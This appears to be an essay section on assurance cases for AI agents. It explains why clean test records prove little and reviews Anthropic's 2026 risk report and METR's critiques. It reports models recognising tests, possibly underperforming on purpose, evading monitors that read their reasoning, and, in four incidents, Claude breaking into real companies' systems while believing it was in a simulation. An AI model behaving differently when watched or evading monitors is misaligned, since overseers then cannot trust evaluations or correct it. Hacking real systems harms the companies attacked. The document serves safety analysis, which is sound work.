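If the operator needs all four claims to hold and is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the main claim could be as low as 80%, because the doubts add up. If it is only 60% confident in the second claim, it cannot be more than 60% confident in the main claim, however good the evidence for the other three is.

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and they may look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons to doubt it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the relevant dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. An operator should therefore ask someone outside the project to look for reasons to doubt the case, and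 be careful about how much it infers from a good record.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n trials without a failure. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

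p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the procurement agent could therefore still fail once in 1,000 payments, or ten times a month. The table shows how many such trials are needed to rule out lower failure rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Wrong payments a month at that rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 9 days |
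| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3 million | 25 years |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be much lower. If passing requires 3,000 trials without a failure, an agent that fails once in 1,000 payments has a 5% chance of passing, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The test would reject the better agent about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure would reject that agent less often, but the tester would then need about 4,700 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

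Simulated payments are faster than real ones, and a company with enough computing power could run three million in weeks. But somebody has to determine the right answer for each one, which would take 150,000 hours at three minutes per invoice, or about 75 years of full-time work. Software can check some of the answers, but probably not those for the ambiguous invoices on which the agent is most likely to fail.

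Whether this matters depends on the cost of a failure. For a misdirected payment of $918, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 is more than enough. But suppose the agent also sends 10,000 emails a month, and revealing confidential prices in one would cost $2 million. Even at one leak in a million emails, the expected loss would be $20,000 a month. Testing can't show that the agent is reliable enough, so the operator has to block its access to the prices.

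### The argument from aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered failure rates as low as one failure per billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on 1,000 machines running at once.

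Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by running several programs, written by separate teams, and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm that the failures are independent without testing for as long as before. AI agents that use similar models share failures, which suggests that the objection applies to them too.

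In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for a period without failures should give it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. By similar reasoning, an observer who has seen 10,000 correct payments and nothing else should give the agent a 50% chance of making the next 10,000 without an error, and only about an 8% chance of getting through a year without one.

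These papers are a reason to distrust any claim that tests alone have shown an agent almost never does something catastrophic. But most agents do not need to be as reliable as flight controls. The procurement agent saves money even if it makes ten mistakes a month, so the papers are no reason to reject it.

### Ways to need fewer trials

An operator rarely starts with no opinion. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the agent never leaks prices, and otherwise expects a leak in one of every 10,000 emails. After 3,000 clean trials, it should be 57% confident that the agent never leaks, and after 30,000 it should be 95% confident. If it had started at 90%, the first 3,000 trials would have raised its confidence only to 92%. Almost all of that 92% comes from the starting belief, which needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that experience with similar systems,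 good development methods and other indirect evidence can help, but not enough to support claims of reliability as high as aircraft require.

Formal proof of the surrounding software is a stronger reply, because the operator no longer has to show that the model will respect the limits the software enforces. If a proof covers every request to the payment system, the agent cannot exceed its cap, however many unusual invoices it receives. But the proof does not establish how often the agent will choose the wrong supplier.

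Real use provides trials without separate testing, but they are useful as evidence only if somebody notices the errors. If staff notice a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). After three months and 30,000 payments with no known errors, an operator that would notice every error can rule out error rates above 1 in 10,000, while one that would notice half can rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000. The clean record provides no evidence about errors that nobody would notice. Real use also exposes the organisation to losses while it collects the data, so caps and approvals have to be in place first.

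Narrowing the agent's task can help most. If the agent pays only fixed monthly bills from 50 known suppliers, a few thousand trials can cover most of the cases it will meet. An operator that narrows the task this far may no longer need an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these alternatives may carry less risk.

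### When the trials are misleading

The 3/n rule assumes that test cases resemble real ones. Suppose 2% of the procurement agent's real invoices are in a foreign currency, none of the 3,000 test invoices are, and the agent gets a tenth of the foreign ones wrong. It will make 20 errors a month on these alone, twice what the bound allows. Another 100,000 trials without foreign invoices would not reveal the problem. Drawing the test cases at random from recent invoices largely solves this until the organisation starts buying from a new country. Mirto and colleagues add that conventional tests use stable stand-ins for an agent's surroundings, while deployed agents depend on changing data, outside services and people's responses.

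The system also has to stay the same during the trials. If a vendor replaces the model every six months, the procurement agent makes at most 60,000 payments with any one version. Even if none of them failed, a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 would still be possible, and the count restarts with the next version. Evidence from the old model is still relevant if the new one is similar, but the operator has to judge how similar it is.

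Attacks break the assumptions more seriously, because an attacker does not choose invoices at random. Even after 3,000 clean trials, there may still be a wording that makes the agent pay a fraudster every time. An attacker can buy access to the same commercial model, search for that wording privately, and use it only once it works, so the operator's monitor would never see the failed attempts. A single failure rate under attack therefore means little. It is more useful for the operator to estimate the most an attacker could take and how much effort the attack would require.

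### Models that recognise tests

The last assumption is that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation to achieve good results. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

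The newest models often recognise tests, or at least write that they might be in one. GPT-6 Astra did so in most of its simulated security challenges in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found higher rates of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. OpenAI acknowledged that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

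OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, its safety report on the model, on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model knew it was being tested and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of test awareness. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

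A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use. Researchers can compare its behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, but they count a run as test-aware only if the model writes that it suspects a test. A fall in the number of such runs could mean that the model suspects tests less often or that it mentions its suspicions less often.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its records, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real companies' systems. A model that does things in a simulation that it would not do in the real world can do real harm whenever it mistakes the real world for a simulation.

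Test awareness matters most for claims about the procurement agent's model, such as how often it resists a forged invoice. The operator can make tests harder for the model to recognise by using copies of real invoices and the tools the agent uses in deployment. Test awareness does not affect the tests that send scripted requests to the payment system, because they do not involve the model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

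The most detailed public example of these difficulties is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses risks far larger than misdirected payments. The report was published in August and covers the company's models as of 15 July, the most capable of which are Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. One part considers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

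This part of the report has the structure of an assurance case, with eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
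5. Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
6. It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment that affects most behaviour.
7. The list of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low.

Much depends on the first claim. Anthropic treats the absence of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, which makes sense only if its methods would probably have found such misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the tests would reveal the fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%, but if they would reveal it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges, among the argument's limitations, that its models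 may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples missing from the public one, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

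METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led the reviewers to believe Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

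A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. An inspector could agree that a bridge is safe because only bicycles use it, but find the calculations of its strength inadequate. The inspector would stop agreeing once lorries used the bridge, and METR might likewise stop agreeing as models become more capable. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had accepted a similar conclusion partly because the models had limited abilities. In its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about test awareness, which it thought might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests.

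There may be little time to develop better arguments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A case that depends on limited capabilities therefore needs an expiry date, like the record for the seven-day rule on bank details.

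Anthropic's claims about automated research show another weakness. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Its models had reached the top of the available tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR examined the question again after Anthropic's August report, using a private version of the report and extensive other data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

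Wider access did not settle the question of research speed, because much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed most of this evidence from the published assessment to avoid helping other developers, so other readers can check METR's reasoning only in part.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying safety claims. On this view, companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could show to be true or false, there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. Anthropic's eight claims partly address the first problem, since METR could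 identify what it found inadequate, but they do little about the lack of reliable measurements.

An organisation that buys a model needs an assurance case for its own use of the model and cannot rely on the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophic risk, so it could be correct even if the model paid the wrong supplier every day.

### Whether resilience avoids the problem

The difficulty of proving that failures are rare is a good argument for resilience, because a spending cap holds however often the agent fails. But recovery controls can fail too, and the same statistics apply to them. Suppose staff hold a recovery drill every month for a year and succeed in all 12. The 3/n rule is less accurate for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, so the operator still cannot rule out that recovery would fail in one emergency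 out of five. Tests of a spending cap are much easier to repeat, because a computer can submit thousands of requests in an hour. An operator should therefore rely more on automatic limits than on a complicated response that staff can practise only occasionally.

Combining the two kinds of control can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose the operator wants unrecovered harm in fewer than one payment in a million. It would need three million clean trials if it tested only the agent. If it can show that recovery fails at most once in 100 attempts, the agent can fail up to once in 10,000 payments and still meet the target. Showing both takes about 30,000 clean payments and 300 successful recoveries. Confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, because each part has a 5% chance of being wrong.

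This calculation assumes that recovery is no more likely to fail when the agent fails. At PocketOS, one deletion removed both the live data and the backups stored with it, so the assumption would have been badly wrong. Butler and Finelli's objection also applies, since no practical number of drills can prove that the two kinds of failure are independent. The operator can still look for and remove shared causes, such as one administrator account that controls both the agent and its backups.

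Recovery also depends on detecting failures in time, and evidence about detection can be misleading. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for incidents and found three. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a group of records from tests that had internet access. Staff noticed these only in August, while assembling material for METR, and then found a fourth incident. The August risk report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that guards against chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the disclosures, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An ordinary operator can overlook such gaps too, since a company that specialises in AI did.

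For irreversible actions, recovery drills provide no evidence, so the operator has to show that its block on the agent's access works.

### Accepting what remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains when all controls are in place. The operator can estimate it for the procurement agent's ordinary errors. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong payments above $10,000, an average of $1,200 a month in these payments and $9,000 in smaller ones still gets through. Recovering half the money leaves a loss of $5,100. The agent saves about 493 hours of work a month after reviews, worth roughly $19,700, so the organisation gains about $14,600 before paying for the agent and its other controls.

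The risk of a large attack is harder to estimate, but the operator can work out how often one would have to happen to cancel the agent's gain of about $175,000 a year. For a $1 million loss, that is about once in six years. The operator does not have the data to show that such attacks are rarer than that. It could lower the daily cap or buy insurance. If it could not survive a single $1 million loss, it should reject the arrangement even if the average outcome looks favourable.

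A named person with authority over the budget should accept the residual risk in writing, for a fixed period. The manager who wants the agent released is a poor choice for this role. The record should include unresolved doubts as well as estimated losses, so that anyone investigating a later incident knows what to ask.

Some of the harm would fall on people outside the organisation. A small supplier could miss payroll because the agent wrongly held its invoice, and an employee's medical details could leak from a clinic's bill. The operator cannot accept these risks for them merely because the agent saves it money. The operator should cover a supplier's costs after a late payment and prevent the agent from sending any medical details.
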